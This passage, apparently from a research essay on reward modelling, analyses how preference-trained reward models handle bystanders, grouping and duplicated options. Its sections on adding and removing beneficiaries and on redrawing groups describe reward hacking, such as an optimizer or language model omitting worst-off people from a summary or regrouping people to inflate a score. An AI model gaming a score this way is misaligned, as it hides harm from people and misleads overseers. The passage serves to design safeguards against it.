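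The averaging also ignores how much better one option is than another. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry fitting ranks options by their Borda score even when the choices depend on hidden context. With two options, this means ranking by the share of comparisons won. Suppose the bystander is at 0 in 60% of comparisons and at 15 in the other 40%. Then (5, 5) beats (4, 9) by 5 to 4 in the first group and loses by 15 to 17 in the second. It wins more comparisons, so it gets the higher reward, but its average running score is 9.0, against 9.2 for (4, 9). If annotators had reported scores instead of choices, least-squares regression would have learned the averages and ranked (4, 9) first.

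To detect such problems, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer. When they tested it on a dataset that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, it detected the conflict between the two. Developers could infer from a wide range that something is missing from the record, but not that the missing thing is a bystander. Modelling hidden types of annotator may not help either. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report that identifying such types requires rankings of three or more answers, not just choices between pairs. Recording the bystanders from the start is simpler than either method.

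Even then, the model may not use the information. Reward models usually convert a prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compute the score from that. If adding the bystander changes neither the embedding of (5, 5) nor that of (4, 9), the scores can't change either, and the reversal is lost.

A more detailed embedding can remove one kind of prediction error and still leave another. Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's avoidable error into embedding loss, which comes from merging answers that annotators treat differently, and agreement cost, which comes from preferences that the embedding keeps apart but no scalar reward can fit at once. In their three-answer cycle, an embedding with one yes-or-no feature merges the first and third answers, so the model predicts 50% for that pair when the true figure is one-third. Adding a second feature separates all three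 answers and removes the embedding loss, but the error from the cycle remains as agreement cost.

They prove, under a mild condition, that a lower bound on embedding loss never rises as the embedding becomes more detailed, while a lower bound on agreement cost never falls. In tests on synthetic data and on people's preferences among jokes and types of sushi, the total error was often lowest for an embedding of intermediate size. Training the embedding and the reward together does not guarantee an embedding of that size.

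This trade-off doesn't justify hiding bystanders from the model. A reversal between two prompts isn't a cycle, so an embedding that distinguishes the prompts can fit both rankings without lowering agreement further. Agreement would fall for the annotator who drops bystanders from each comparison, because that annotator's choices do form a cycle.

### Judging side by side and judging alone

Annotators usually see two answers together, but a reward model scores each one separately. People's judgements can differ between these two situations. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews an experiment about a dispute between neighbours. In one settlement the participant would get $600 and the neighbour $800, and in another each would get $500. When participants saw both, 75% found the $600 settlement more acceptable.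 When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher.

Participants compared the settlements in one condition and used a rating scale in the other, which might explain part of the difference. A second experiment avoided this by asking for a salary offer in every condition. One programmer had written 70 programs in the relevant language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Participants who saw both programmers offered the experienced one more ($33,200 against $31,200), but participants who saw only one programmer offered the experienced one less ($26,800 against $32,700).

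Hsee and colleagues' explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. Few people know whether 70 programs is a lot, but 4.9 out of 5 is clearly good. Similarly, a participant who sees only one settlement may not know whether $600 is a good result, but can see that the neighbour gets more.

The two settlements give the neighbour different amounts, so the neighbour isn't a bystander. The switch is closer to menu dependence, since the ranking changes when raters can see the other option. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the side-by-side choices would put the $600 settlement ahead by about 1.1, while a model trained on the separate ratings would put the equal split first. If developers pool the two kinds of data without recording which is which, the format of the question becomes hidden context. Someone who receives a single answer from the trained system also judges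 it alone, and may disagree with a reward learned from pairs.

The same explanation suggests how bystanders could affect ratings. Hsee and colleagues argue that a test score of 590 looks good to someone who believes the average is 500 and bad to someone who believes it is 600. A bystander at 15 could make 9 look low when an annotator rates one distribution alone. The effect might shrink when the annotator can compare that distribution with a second one. Their experiments didn't test this. Before training on reversals found in single ratings, developers could check whether they also appear when annotators see the options side by side.

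### Whether the answers are preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should first find out whether annotators' answers express preferences at all. They looked at how often an annotator rated two very similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. This happened in 20% of 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and in 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms, a dataset about harmful prompts. The PluriHarms figure overstates the inconsistency, because one prompt was more harmful than the other in 392 of those pairs. In the 281 pairs whose prompts meant the same thing, the ratings differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time.

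PRISM also contained 44 cases in which an annotator gave ratings at least 15 points apart to exactly the same exchange. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 57% of these as non-attitudes, meaning answers with no real preference behind them. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The 57% covers only these inconsistent repeats, so it isn't an estimate of the share of non-attitudes among all answers.

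The inconsistency affects the combined labels rather than simply averaging out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated content about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering produces better reward models.

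Filtering could also remove genuine reversals. Two prompts that differ only in whether a bystander is at 3 or at 15 have nearly the same wording, so a program that searches for similar prompts would probably pair them. It would then mark an annotator who sincerely reverses as inconsistent, and the filter would erase the reversal before training. To prevent this, developers would need to label changes in bystanders as real differences before measuring consistency, as Ghafouri and colleagues worked out in advance which PluriHarms prompts deserved different ratings.

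## Adding and removing beneficiaries

A reward model can preserve a reversal only if its input describes the bystanders, and an optimizer can manipulate that description. It can change who exists, for example through births and deaths, or change who is counted without changing the population. Changing the population usually takes effort, but changing who is counted may only require deleting a row from a table.

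### Dropping the worst-off person

Three people at (1, 5, 5) have a running score of 7, which is their total of 11 minus a gap of 4. If the person at 1 drops out of the counted set, the score rises to 10. If that person then falls from 1 to 0, the score stays at 10, but the score over all three people drops from 7 to 5. This is an exploit by the score over the original three, and also by the pure-loss standard, because one person has lost and nobody has gained.

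Excluding the person harms nobody by itself, but it makes the score 3 points too high and removes any reward for looking after them. A developer watching the score would see it rise when the person is excluded and stay the same when the harm occurs.

Which people are worth dropping depends on the formula. With three or more people, dropping the worst-off changes the running score by the second-lowest welfare minus twice the lowest, which is 5 − 2 = 3 here. Dropping the worst-off from (4, 5, 6) would lower the score from 13 to 10. If everyone's welfare is positive, dropping anyone else always lowers it. Average welfare gives a broader incentive, because it rises whenever someone below the average drops out, so removing the person at 4 from (4, 5, 6) raises it from 5 to 5.5. (Separable sums have incentives of this kind too. Total welfare rises when someone below zero drops out.)

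The counted set can also grow by including someone who already existed. In the running example, adding such a person at 15 raises the score of (5, 5) by 5 and puts (4, 9) ahead of it.

An optimizer may easily gain control over who is counted. A language model that writes the summary a reward model uses to judge a plan can leave someone out. If a company's score covers only active users, anyone who stops using the product disappears from the data. The optimizer doesn't have to intend the omission, since training reinforces whatever raises the score.

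### Adding people to both options

Tarsney and Thomas worked out what happens to non-separable rankings as the number of bystanders grows. Average utilitarianism, for example, comes to agree with critical-level utilitarianism, which adds up how far each person's welfare lies above or below a fixed level, here the bystanders' average welfare.

Write V(X) for that sum over a group X, and |X| for the number of people in it. If the bystanders Z have average welfare c, adding X to them moves the overall average by

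V(X) / (|X| + |Z|)

When there are few bystanders, a large group has a noticeably larger divisor than a small one. When there are very many, the divisors are almost equal, and the group with the larger V wins. Tarsney and Thomas prove that if V(X) is greater than V(Y), average utilitarianism ranks X with the bystanders above Y with the bystanders once

|Z| > (|X| · V(Y) − |Y| · V(X)) / (V(X) − V(Y))

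In an invented example, the choice is between adding 10 people at welfare 6 and adding 100 people at welfare 2. With no bystanders, adding the 10 people gives the higher average welfare. If there are bystanders, all at 0, V is 60 for the small group and 200 for the large one, so the threshold is (100 × 60 − 10 × 200) / (200 − 60), or about 28.6 bystanders. With 28 bystanders, the small group still gives the higher average, at 1.58 to 1.56, but with 29 the large group does, at 1.55 to 1.54.

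The number needed depends heavily on how well off the bystanders are.

| Bystanders' average welfare | Bystanders needed for the 100 people at 2 to win |
|---|---|
| −1 | 18 |
| 0 | 29 |
| 1 | 81 |
| 1.5 | 801 |
| 2 | No number is enough |

The cut-off is an average of about 1.56. Critical-level utilitarianism also prefers the small group when its critical level is above that number. It takes 286 bystanders at 0 to switch the choice from 100 people at 6 to 1,000 people at 2. The number needed grows with the size of the groups, so no single number of bystanders works for every choice.

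Some of the resulting verdicts are hard to defend. Tarsney and Thomas show that, under average utilitarianism, adding people whose lives are worse than nothing can be better than adding people whose lives are worth living, a result they call Strong Sadistic Addition. This may require very few bystanders. With six bystanders at welfare 5, adding 10 people at −1 gives an average of 1.25, while adding 100 people at 1 gives about 1.23.

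Egalitarian rankings are open to the same influence. One of the rankings described earlier subtracts α times the number of people times the average difference between two people. As the background grows, it converges with a sum in which a person at w contributes

w − 2α · MD(w, D) + α · MD(D)

Here D is the distribution of welfare among the bystanders, MD(w, D) is the average distance between w and their welfare levels, and MD(D) is the average difference among the bystanders. With α at 0.4 and many bystanders all at 5, (5, 5) scores 10 and (4, 7) scores 8.6. If the bystanders are all at 0, or all at 10, the ranking follows total welfare and (4, 7) ranks higher. Someone who chose the bystanders' welfare could therefore control how much inequality affected the ranking.

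Adding bystanders can also make a ranking depart from the ranking by total welfare. Geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism multiplies the welfare of the worst-off person by β, that of the next by β², and so on, with β between 0 and 1. At β = 0.9, one person at 98 and one at 1,000 score far higher than two people at 99. Tarsney and Thomas point out that adding enough bystanders at 100 reverses this order. At this value of β, it takes 86, because the person at 1,000 is then ranked 88th and has almost no weight.

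These results don't cover the running score, whose penalty does not grow with the population, but that score is even easier to influence. Adding just two bystanders, one at 0 and one at 15, fixes the gap at 15 for both (5, 5) and (4, 9), so the score ranks them by total welfare alone.

### Steering someone else's choices

Tarsney and Thomas describe how one party could use this deliberately. In their example, everyone in the Milky Way is an average utilitarian and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy is a total utilitarian. The two galaxies can exchange messages but cannot otherwise affect each other. The Andromedans create an astronomical number of beings with welfare close to zero, such as small, short-lived animals with mostly bland experiences, and send evidence that they have done so. The Milky Way's inhabitants now have a huge background population whose average welfare is near zero. They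 still follow average utilitarianism, but their choices come close to maximizing total welfare, as the Andromedans wanted.

According to the 2020 version of their paper, creating a being probably costs more the further its welfare is from zero, so bland lives may be cheap enough for the plan to beat spending everything on good lives directly. Influencing egalitarians could cost more, because it may require beings at many different levels of welfare. The two-person case above suggests that this depends on the measure of inequality.

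Only the party with the non-separable ranking can be influenced in this way. A total utilitarian's choices in one galaxy don't depend on how many people live in the other or how well they live, unless the galaxies affect each other causally. Average utilitarianism can even be self-defeating, because if average welfare is positive, the presence of average utilitarians gives total utilitarians a reason to add beings with zero welfare, which lowers the average. Tarsney and Thomas nevertheless don't treat this as a weighty reason to reject non-additive views, since nearly every agent, including total utilitarians, is open to some form of exploitation.

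Unlike the Andromedans, an optimizer trained to raise the average over everyone gains from a high average. It would have no reason to add 29 people at 0 to the 10 at 6, because doing so cuts the average from 6 to 1.54. The risk comes from someone with other aims, such as a user who wants a particular decision, or from a training setup that rewards each decision separately and never penalizes the optimizer for the earlier fall in the average.

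Adding the bystander at 15 raises the running score as well as changing the later verdict, so an optimizer is directly rewarded for doing it. Adding badly-off people can also raise the score, as long as each newcomer has more than half the welfare of the current worst-off person. Starting from (5, 5), adding people at 3, 2 and 1.5 in turn raises the score from 10 to 11, 12 and then 13, while average welfare falls from 5 to 3.3.

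### Whether a large existing population helps

Tarsney and Thomas reply that real opportunities for such manipulation may be limited. If a very large population already exists beyond anyone's reach, the Andromedans can hardly change its size or average welfare. They conservatively estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, compared with fewer than 10¹⁰ humans alive today. Weighting animals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons cuts the figure to about 10¹³, still a thousand times the present human population.

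This reply gives little protection to a reward model that counts only a few people. Suppose a model scores average welfare over 1,000 existing users at 3, and the choice is again between adding 10 people at 6 and adding 100 people at 2. The model initially scores adding the 10 higher. Adding 958 users at 0 reverses the ranking, and someone could do this with empty accounts if the developer did not check them. The number needed grows in proportion to the population already in the score, so with 10¹⁷ beings at 3 in the background, it would take about 9.3 × 10¹⁶ additions.

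Including everyone who has ever lived in the background population would make manipulation harder, but it would also defeat the purpose of a non-separable score. The ranking would become almost separable, so most of the reversals that the developers wanted to keep would disappear. They would get nearly the same choices from a critical-level or prioritarian sum, and would still have to estimate the welfare of prehistoric animals to know which sum the ranking approximated.

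The Andromedans also had to create real beings and send proof. A reward model that reads text may respond to a description of extra people, so an optimizer could influence it without creating anyone. Checking that the people described exist is therefore a separate safeguard from choosing a robust formula.

### More recipients, less concern for equality

Reward models may also learn from their annotators to give equality less weight when there are more recipients. In *The Psychology of Inequality in Allocation Decisions*, Tor (2018) asked participants to divide resources among others, trading equality against either efficiency (the largest overall value) or equity (rewards in line with each recipient's contribution). They preferred equality more strongly when there were fewer recipients. Garcia, Tor and Limberg, in *N-Equality in Allocations*, call this the N-Equality hypothesis and report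 the same pattern in experiments, a large cross-national sample and naturally occurring data.

Tor proposes social comparison as the mechanism. People compare themselves readily with one or two others but less with a crowd, and allocators seem to apply the same pattern to the recipients. In his studies, social comparison appeared to explain the effect, while fairness did not. The effect also held when allocators knew that recipients would not learn what the others got, so allocators are probably not just predicting that recipients will be envious.

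The extra people in these studies are recipients, not strictly bystanders, but a reward model could generalize from such judgements to bystanders. Suppose it learned to multiply the gap penalty by 2/n for n people, which leaves the running score unchanged for two people and weakens the penalty for larger groups. Adding two bystanders at 5 would then put (4, 9) ahead of (5, 5), by 20.5 to 20. Under the ordinary running score, (5, 5) would still win by 20 to 18. An optimizer could therefore weaken the gap penalty by adding unremarkable people to the description.

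*Preferences for Giving Versus Preferences for Redistribution* (Mollerstrom, Strulov-Shlain and Taubinsky, 2021) found a more mixed pattern. Online participants were placed in groups of 4 or 200, half of them rich with 350 cents and half poor with 10 cents. Each participant decided what to do if assigned to the rich half, at costs of 80, 100 and 120 cents. The main analysis covered 1,307 people.

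| Decision | Groups of 4 | Groups of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for every rich player to pay and every poor player to gain 100 cents | 50.9% | 48.9% |
| Give 100 cents, split among all poor players | 33.4% | 15.1% |
| Give 100 cents to "a random one" of the poor players | 43.1% | 34.4% |
| Give 100 cents to "your paired" poor player | 50.6% | 48.7% |

Support for redistribution hardly changed with group size, although the standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly −3 to 7 percentage points for the difference, so a small effect is possible. When gifts were split among all the poor players, giving fell by more than half in large groups, but each poor player got only 1 cent in a large group, compared with 50 cents in a small one. The drop may therefore reflect how little a gift could achieve in a large group rather than a weaker concern for equality.

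These participants were spending their own money, whereas Tor's allocators had no stake in the outcome, and annotators usually have none either. Still, the votes show that concern for equality does not always weaken as the number of people grows. Developers could test how their own annotators respond by giving them the same choice with different numbers of recipients.

The last two rows of the table also suggest that people's sense of who counts is easy to shift. In groups of 200, calling the recipient "your paired" player instead of "a random one" raised giving by about 14 points, although the recipient gained 100 cents either way. Mollerstrom and colleagues think the "paired" wording led participants to see themselves as part of a pair.

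### Users who leave and pupils who miss the test

People can leave the counted set without anyone removing them. If a service has 80 users whose satisfaction is 8 and 20 whose satisfaction is 3, the average is 7. The average rises to about 7.4 if half of the dissatisfied users leave and to 8 if all of them do, even though the service has not improved for anyone.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) gave an early formal account of this process in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. In their model, the number of users in each group depends on how many stay and how many arrive, and people are less likely to stay when the system makes larger errors for them. Developers then retrain the system to minimize average error over whoever remains. A badly served group shrinks, so it has less influence on the next round of training, and its service can get even worse.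 Hashimoto and colleagues showed that this loop can make an initially fair system unfair.

"Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization" proposes minimizing the worst average error over all populations close enough to the observed one. This limits the average error for any group above a certain size, without requiring developers to know who belongs to it. In a text-autocomplete task, the method improved satisfaction among minority users.

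Later work showed that common fairness rules may not stop the loop. Zhang, Khalili and colleagues modelled arrivals and departures under several of these rules in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019). They found that a group could still shrink, or even vanish from the data, if the rule did not match what made its members stay. For instance, equalizing approval rates won't keep people who leave because the system makes more mistakes about them.

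Schools are a clearer case of deliberate exclusion, because officials judge schools by test results and schools have some say in who takes the test. In a class with scores of 30, 60, 70 and 80, exempting the weakest pupil raises the average from 60 to 70. Figlio and Getzler (2002), in *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, studied schools in Florida, where certain disability classifications kept a pupil's results out of the school's grade. After the state introduced its testing regime, schools became more likely to classify low-income and previously low-scoring pupils as disabled. Cullen and Reback (2006), in *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, found that Texas schools strategically exempted pupils to a moderate extent under the state's accountability system of the 1990s.

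Reclassification shows that institutions respond to the incentive to drop low scorers, even when the change requires paperwork and leaves a record. Neither study establishes that the pupils ended up worse off, and some may have received help they needed, so reclassification is not automatically an exploit as defined here.

### Fixing the list in advance

The most direct safeguard is to decide who counts before the optimizer acts, and to score every option over the same list. If the list for (1, 5, 5) contains all three people, leaving one out of a report no longer removes that person from the score. When the person at 1 falls to 0, the score drops from 7 to 5. Adding the empty accounts no longer changes the score either, because a fixed list excludes new arrivals.

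Developers then need a rule for people whose welfare they can no longer observe. Assigning them the average of the others would bring back the reward for losing track of anyone below that average. Using the last known value removes this reward but misses later harm, so the score in the example would stay at 7 after the person fell to 0. A pessimistic value, such as 0, lowers the score to 5 as soon as contact ends. This gives the optimizer a reason to keep track of people, but may also lead it to pester those who left for good reasons. Contacting a random sample of the missing people would provide better values than any of these rules.

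Births are harder to handle, because the list cannot include people whose existence depends on the decision. If these people carry no weight, the optimizer can ignore their suffering. Suppose a plan raises two listed people from (5, 5) to (6, 6) by creating a third person at −10. The listed score rises from 10 to 12, but the score over everyone falls to −14. If newcomers count as soon as they are born, the optimizer is again rewarded for creating people who raise the score.

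A partial solution is to list places instead of names, such as one for each child born in a district next year. Tarsney and Thomas note that future people can belong to the background even if their identities depend on present choices, as long as the number of people at each level of welfare stays the same. Listing places works when a decision changes only which children are born, but not when it changes how many are born.

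Deaths create the opposite problem. If the dead are dropped from the list, the death of the person at 1 raises the score of (1, 5, 5) from 7 to 10. Keeping them on the list at 0 prevents this, but over a long enough period everyone on the list will be at 0. Scoring lifetime welfare, as Tarsney and Thomas do, avoids both problems, because an early death shortens a life but does not remove it from the record. The developer must then estimate welfare over whole lives, including the years a person would otherwise have had.

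Counting only people who are alive now or will live later can produce waste even when nobody acts in bad faith. Tarsney and Thomas describe two agents, A and B, who both maximize average welfare among these people. A must create either one person with welfare 0, who will die before B chooses, or one person with welfare −1, who will still be alive then. B will then create either three people with welfare 5 or one person with welfare 6.

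If A creates the person at 0, B ignores that person and chooses the one at 6, which A scores at an average of 3. If A creates the person at −1, B chooses the three people at 5, because that gives an average of 3.5, while choosing the one at 6 gives 2.5. A therefore creates the worse life to influence B. Both agents would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which A would score at 3.75 and B at 5. If the person at 0 had stayed on B's list after death, B would have compared 3.75 with 3 and chosen the three at 5.

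New users make a permanent list of beneficiaries impractical. A service that still scored only its first 1,000 users after several years would ignore almost everyone it served. Developers could add newcomers on fixed dates, by a rule that the optimizer does not control, and never remove anyone. Both sides of any comparison would use the same version of the list, since changing it between decisions can let an optimizer earn reward for a series of changes that ends where it started.

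The optimizer might still influence who signs up. A system that attracts easily satisfied users can raise the average while its older users become less happy. If 100 users fall from 6 to 5 while 300 new ones join at 8, the overall average rises from 6 to 7.25. Scoring each year's arrivals separately would reveal the first group's loss.

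## Redrawing the groups in which people are described

A fixed list settles who counts, but a score can also depend on how those people are grouped. Reports often give averages by region, hospital or income bracket instead of a figure for each person, and a reward model given such a report scores the averages. Whoever draws the groups can then change the score without changing anyone's welfare.

### The lowest group average

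Suppose the reward is the lowest group average, which a developer might choose so that no group falls far behind. Four people have welfare levels of 1, 5, 9 and 5. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

| Groups | Group averages | Score |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 5} and {9, 5} | 3 and 7 | 3 |
| {1, 9} and {5, 5} | 5 and 5 | 5 |
| {0, 9} and {5, 5} | 4.5 and 5 | 4.5 |

The second row contains the same people as the first, paired differently, and its score is 2 points higher. In the third row, the worst-off person has lost a unit and nobody has gained, but the score is still above the first row's 3. Going from the first row to the third is therefore an exploit by the pure-loss standard. Under the original grouping, the same loss would have cut the score from 3 to 2.5.

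Regrouping allows much larger losses. When paired with the person at 9, the worst-off person could fall from 1 to almost −3 before the score returned to 3. If others lose too, total welfare can drop from 20 to just above 12, because two pairs that each average slightly more than 3 still exceed the original score.

The lowest group average always lies between the welfare of the worst-off person and the average over everyone. If four people have an average welfare of 5 and the worst-off has 1, the lowest group average is 1 when each person forms a separate group and 5 when all four form a single group. Merging two groups never lowers it. An optimizer that is allowed to merge the headings under which a report describes people can therefore turn a reward for helping the worst-off group into a reward for average welfare.

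Requiring every group to improve doesn't solve the problem. If a poor district contains people with welfare levels of 1 and 3 and a rich one contains people at 5 and 9, the averages are 2 and 7. Moving the boundary so that the person at 5 belongs to the poor district raises the averages to 3 and 9. Both districts look better off, although nobody's welfare has changed.

Grouping can also decide whether a bystander causes a reversal. In the earlier choice between (5, 5) and (4, 9), if the two people are in separate groups and there is no bystander, (5, 5) wins by 5 to 4. If a bystander at 15 joins the first person's group, (4, 9) wins by 9 to 5, because the bystander raises the average of the group containing the person at 4. If the bystander joins the second person's group instead, (5, 5) still wins by 5 to 4. An optimizer that can't add or remove bystanders may still be able to choose which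 group they belong to.

### Kidneys for two groups of patients

People's judgements about who should receive something can depend on how the recipients are grouped, so a reward model could learn the same sensitivity from their choices. Colby, DeWitt and Chapman (2015), in *Grouping Promotes Equality*, asked online participants to allocate six kidneys among 12 hypothetical patients. Six patients had a high chance of a successful transplant and six had a low chance, so giving all the kidneys to the high-chance patients would produce the most successes.

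In the first study, 470 participants saw the two sets of patients on either side of a line. Some typed a number of kidneys for each group, while others clicked on individual patients. The chance of success appeared either above each group or under each patient's photograph. 40% of participants gave every kidney to the patients with better prospects when both the information and the decision were at group level, compared with 75% when both were at individual level. In the two mixed conditions, 52% and 55% did so.

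The next two studies kept both the decisions and the information about individual patients, and varied only whether the patients appeared as one group or two. One study named either two hospitals or a single hospital with a joint name. The other labelled the groups "high chance of success" and "low chance of success", which repeated what participants could already read under each patient.

| Study and condition | Two groups | One group |
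|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, with photos, names and ages | 31% | 39% |
| Hospitals, with numbered patients only | 73% | 87% |
| Chance of success, better prospects on the right | 71% | 85% |
| Chance of success, better prospects on the left | 68% | 76% |

The percentages are the shares of participants who gave all six kidneys to the patients with better prospects. The hospital study had 246 participants, and its evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.041). The other study had 1,000 participants and a preregistered analysis plan, and its evidence is much stronger (p = 0.0001).

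The Association for Psychological Science's *Medical Resources Allocated Equally Across Groups, but More Efficiently Across Individuals* overstates the work's results by reporting that people tend to divide organs equally between groups and ignore the chances of success. An equal division would give three kidneys to each group, but even in the condition with the least efficient choices, participants gave an average of 4.53 to the patients with better prospects. In the largest study, grouping lowered the average number given to these patients by only about 0.2 to 0.3.

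Participants who saw two groups were more likely to explain their choices by patients' individual characteristics, such as age, race or appearance (20% against 13%). Colby and colleagues think these explanations were mostly rationalizations, because grouping also made choices less efficient when participants saw no photos, names or ages. This makes the grouping effect harder to defend as a considered moral view. A developer who treated every such choice as a sincere preference would train the reward model to respond to how patients are grouped on the screen.

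### Equality between groups and equality between people

Grouping doesn't always make people more egalitarian, although the kidney studies might suggest that it does. Dividing something equally between groups of different sizes gives individuals unequal shares. If a company has two managers and eight workers and gives each category half of a $10,000 bonus, each manager gets $2,500 and each worker gets $625.

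*A Desire for Equality Produces Inequality in Social Hierarchies* tested this with participants who sorted ten employees into a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked role, then divided a bonus either by category or by individual. In one experiment, 100 Americans chose how many of the ten would be senior engineers and how many would be junior. Dividing by category had no significant effect on inequality overall, but it widened the gap between the average senior's bonus and the average junior's when participants had chosen fewer than 3.6 seniors, and narrowed it when they had chosen more than 4.5.

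That explanation came after the results, so the researchers tested it in a further experiment with about 600 participants. Dividing by category again increased inequality when the higher-ranked group was small (below 4.9 people) and reduced it when that group was large (above 6.2). The habit of treating categories equally can therefore favour either group, depending on their sizes.

Participants who had seen categories judged the resulting inequality less fair when prompted to think about equality between individuals, with an average rating of 2.50 instead of 3.02. A prompt to think about equality between categories made no significant difference. People may therefore endorse equality between individuals more firmly than equality between categories, though a single prompt can't show what they would conclude after longer reflection.

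The direction of the effect varies in other studies too. *Third-Party Allocation of Rewards* (2014) found that people divided rewards more equally among members of one group than among members of two pairs or among separate individuals. In *The Price of Equality* (2015), people maximized profit when dealing with members of their own social category, but gave up both individual and joint profit when dealing with members of another. A developer can't correct for grouping by adding a constant to the weight on equality, because the sign of the correction would depend on the task.

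In *How Subjective Grouping of Options Influences Choice and Allocation*, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) called a more general form of this behaviour partition dependence. People tend to spread money or choices evenly over whatever categories they see, so splitting a category increases its share. If someone divides a $1,200 budget equally among three headings, each gets $400. If an official first splits one heading into two, each of the four gets $300, and the programmes under the original heading get $600 in total. People usually move only part of the way towards an equal division, but an optimizer that writes the headings could exploit even a partial tendency.

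### Equalizing only the part in hand

Welfare also has components, such as income, health and free time, and people may equalize the one they are deciding about while ignoring the rest. Exley and Kessler (2018) studied this in *Equity Concerns are Narrowly Framed*, using small tokens worth 1 cent and large tokens worth 2 cents. In their main experiment, 400 participants decided how to take 80 cents from two other people, who already held different numbers of each type of token.

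In one case, the first person had 140 small tokens and the second had 100, while both had 70 large ones. Taking 60 cents from the first and 20 cents from the second would leave both with $2.20. When the deductions were described in small tokens, 66% of participants chose this option, which also equalized the small tokens. When the same deductions were described in large tokens, 47% did. Just as many took equal amounts from both people, which kept their large tokens equal but left the second person with 40 cents less than the first.

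In other cases the two people started with equal totals but different mixtures of tokens. About 28% of participants made the totals unequal in order to equalize the kind of token they were handling. Across the cases where the two aims conflicted, participants equalized one component at the expense of equal totals in 28% to 48% of decisions. (The upper figure includes some people who may simply have wanted to take the same amount from each person.)

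Poor arithmetic probably doesn't explain the effect. In a version that excluded anyone who couldn't convert tokens into money, people were still 9 to 13 percentage points more likely to choose an option when it equalized the component in the question. Among those who also passed attention checks, the effect was 18 to 21 points. Exley and Kessler suggest that people may focus on one component to simplify the decision, not because they care about it for its own sake.

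Evers, O'Donnell and Inbar (2023) found a related effect in *Arbitrary Fairness in Reward and Punishments*, where judgements of fair rewards and punishments depended strongly on the unit used to express them. For example, if a point is worth $1 to one employee and $2 to another, giving each 100 points is equal in points but not in money.

If a reward model learned these habits, an optimizer could choose which column of a table to equalize. The simplest protection is to add up each person's components before applying any penalty for inequality. This is easy with tokens, which have a fixed exchange rate, but much harder with health and income, where the exchange rate is a moral judgement. A developer who sets it badly can hide a serious inequality in health behind equal totals.

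### Listed groups and their subgroups

Checking several sets of groups at once catches some of these manipulations, but it can miss inequality between combinations of those groups. Suppose a population has equal numbers of northern men, northern women, southern men and southern women, with average welfare of 9, 1, 1 and 9. Men, women, northerners and southerners all average 5. A reward equal to the lowest of these four averages would score this distribution above one in which everyone is at 4.9, although half the population averages 1.

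Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) called this fairness gerrymandering in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. They studied classifiers, which make yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan, and proposed checking a large family of subgroups defined by combinations of attributes. For approval rates, their condition for every subgroup g in the family is

(share of people in g) × |approval rate in g − overall approval rate| ≤ γ

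where γ is a tolerance that the developer chooses. If the four subgroups above had approval rates of 80%, 20%, 20% and 80%, each listed group would have a rate of exactly 50%. Each subgroup would score 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 and fail at a tolerance of 0.05.

The family may contain too many subgroups to check one at a time, so Kearns and colleagues trained the classifier against an auditor that searches for the worst violation. They proved that this search is computationally hard in the worst case and used heuristics in practice. The condition also gives little protection to small subgroups. If a subgroup makes up 1% of the population and gets no approvals, this counts as a violation of only 0.005 when the overall approval rate is 50%.

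Treating every combination of attributes as a separate group can make the groups too small. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, so 5,000 people would average fewer than five per group, and many of the group averages would mostly reflect chance differences.

### Duplicated options and rearranged menus

Near-copies of options can shift a score in much the same way as regrouping people. In the earlier example, adding a paraphrase of B was enough to put B ahead of A in the Borda scores that Bradley–Terry fitting follows. A copy of a third answer, X, can do the same. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 70% of the time, prefer B to X 75% of the time, and are evenly split between A and X. A's Borda score is then 60% and B's is 52.5%. Adding an exact copy of X changes these to about 57% and 60%, because B does well against X and is now compared with it twice as often.

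In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) showed that adding near-duplicate answers can substantially change the reward that standard fitting learns. Their remedy is to give less weight to answers that closely resemble others in the dataset. In the example, X and its copy would each get half the weight of A or B, which restores the original scores of 60% and 52.5%.

The method depends on a good measure of similarity. A measure based on wording would have the same weakness as the consistency filters discussed earlier, which can misclassify a change in someone's welfare as a rephrasing. To compare distributions of welfare, developers would need to measure similarity by what happens to people.

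Judges that read several options together are also sensitive to the order of the options and to which others are present. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve language models to choose between investments described by expected return and risk. The models rejected clearly inferior options and ranked investments consistently. But moving an option to a different place in the menu could change the value a model gave it, and adding a third option that was worse in every respect could change how strongly a model preferred one of the other two.

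A language model chooses by computing a score, called a logit, for each possible reply. At a temperature (the randomness setting) of 1, the gap between two logits determines the odds between the replies, just as a gap between Bradley–Terry rewards does. But the model computes both logits from the whole prompt, so a third option in the prompt can change the gap.

In Buchanan and Foster's tests, the strength of preferences changed more than their order, which reversed only when two options were nearly tied. For example, if one option leads another by 2 points in score and that gap is halved, its chance of being preferred falls from 88% to 73%, but it stays ahead. If the gap moves from 0.2 to −0.3, its chance falls from 55% to 43% and the preference reverses.

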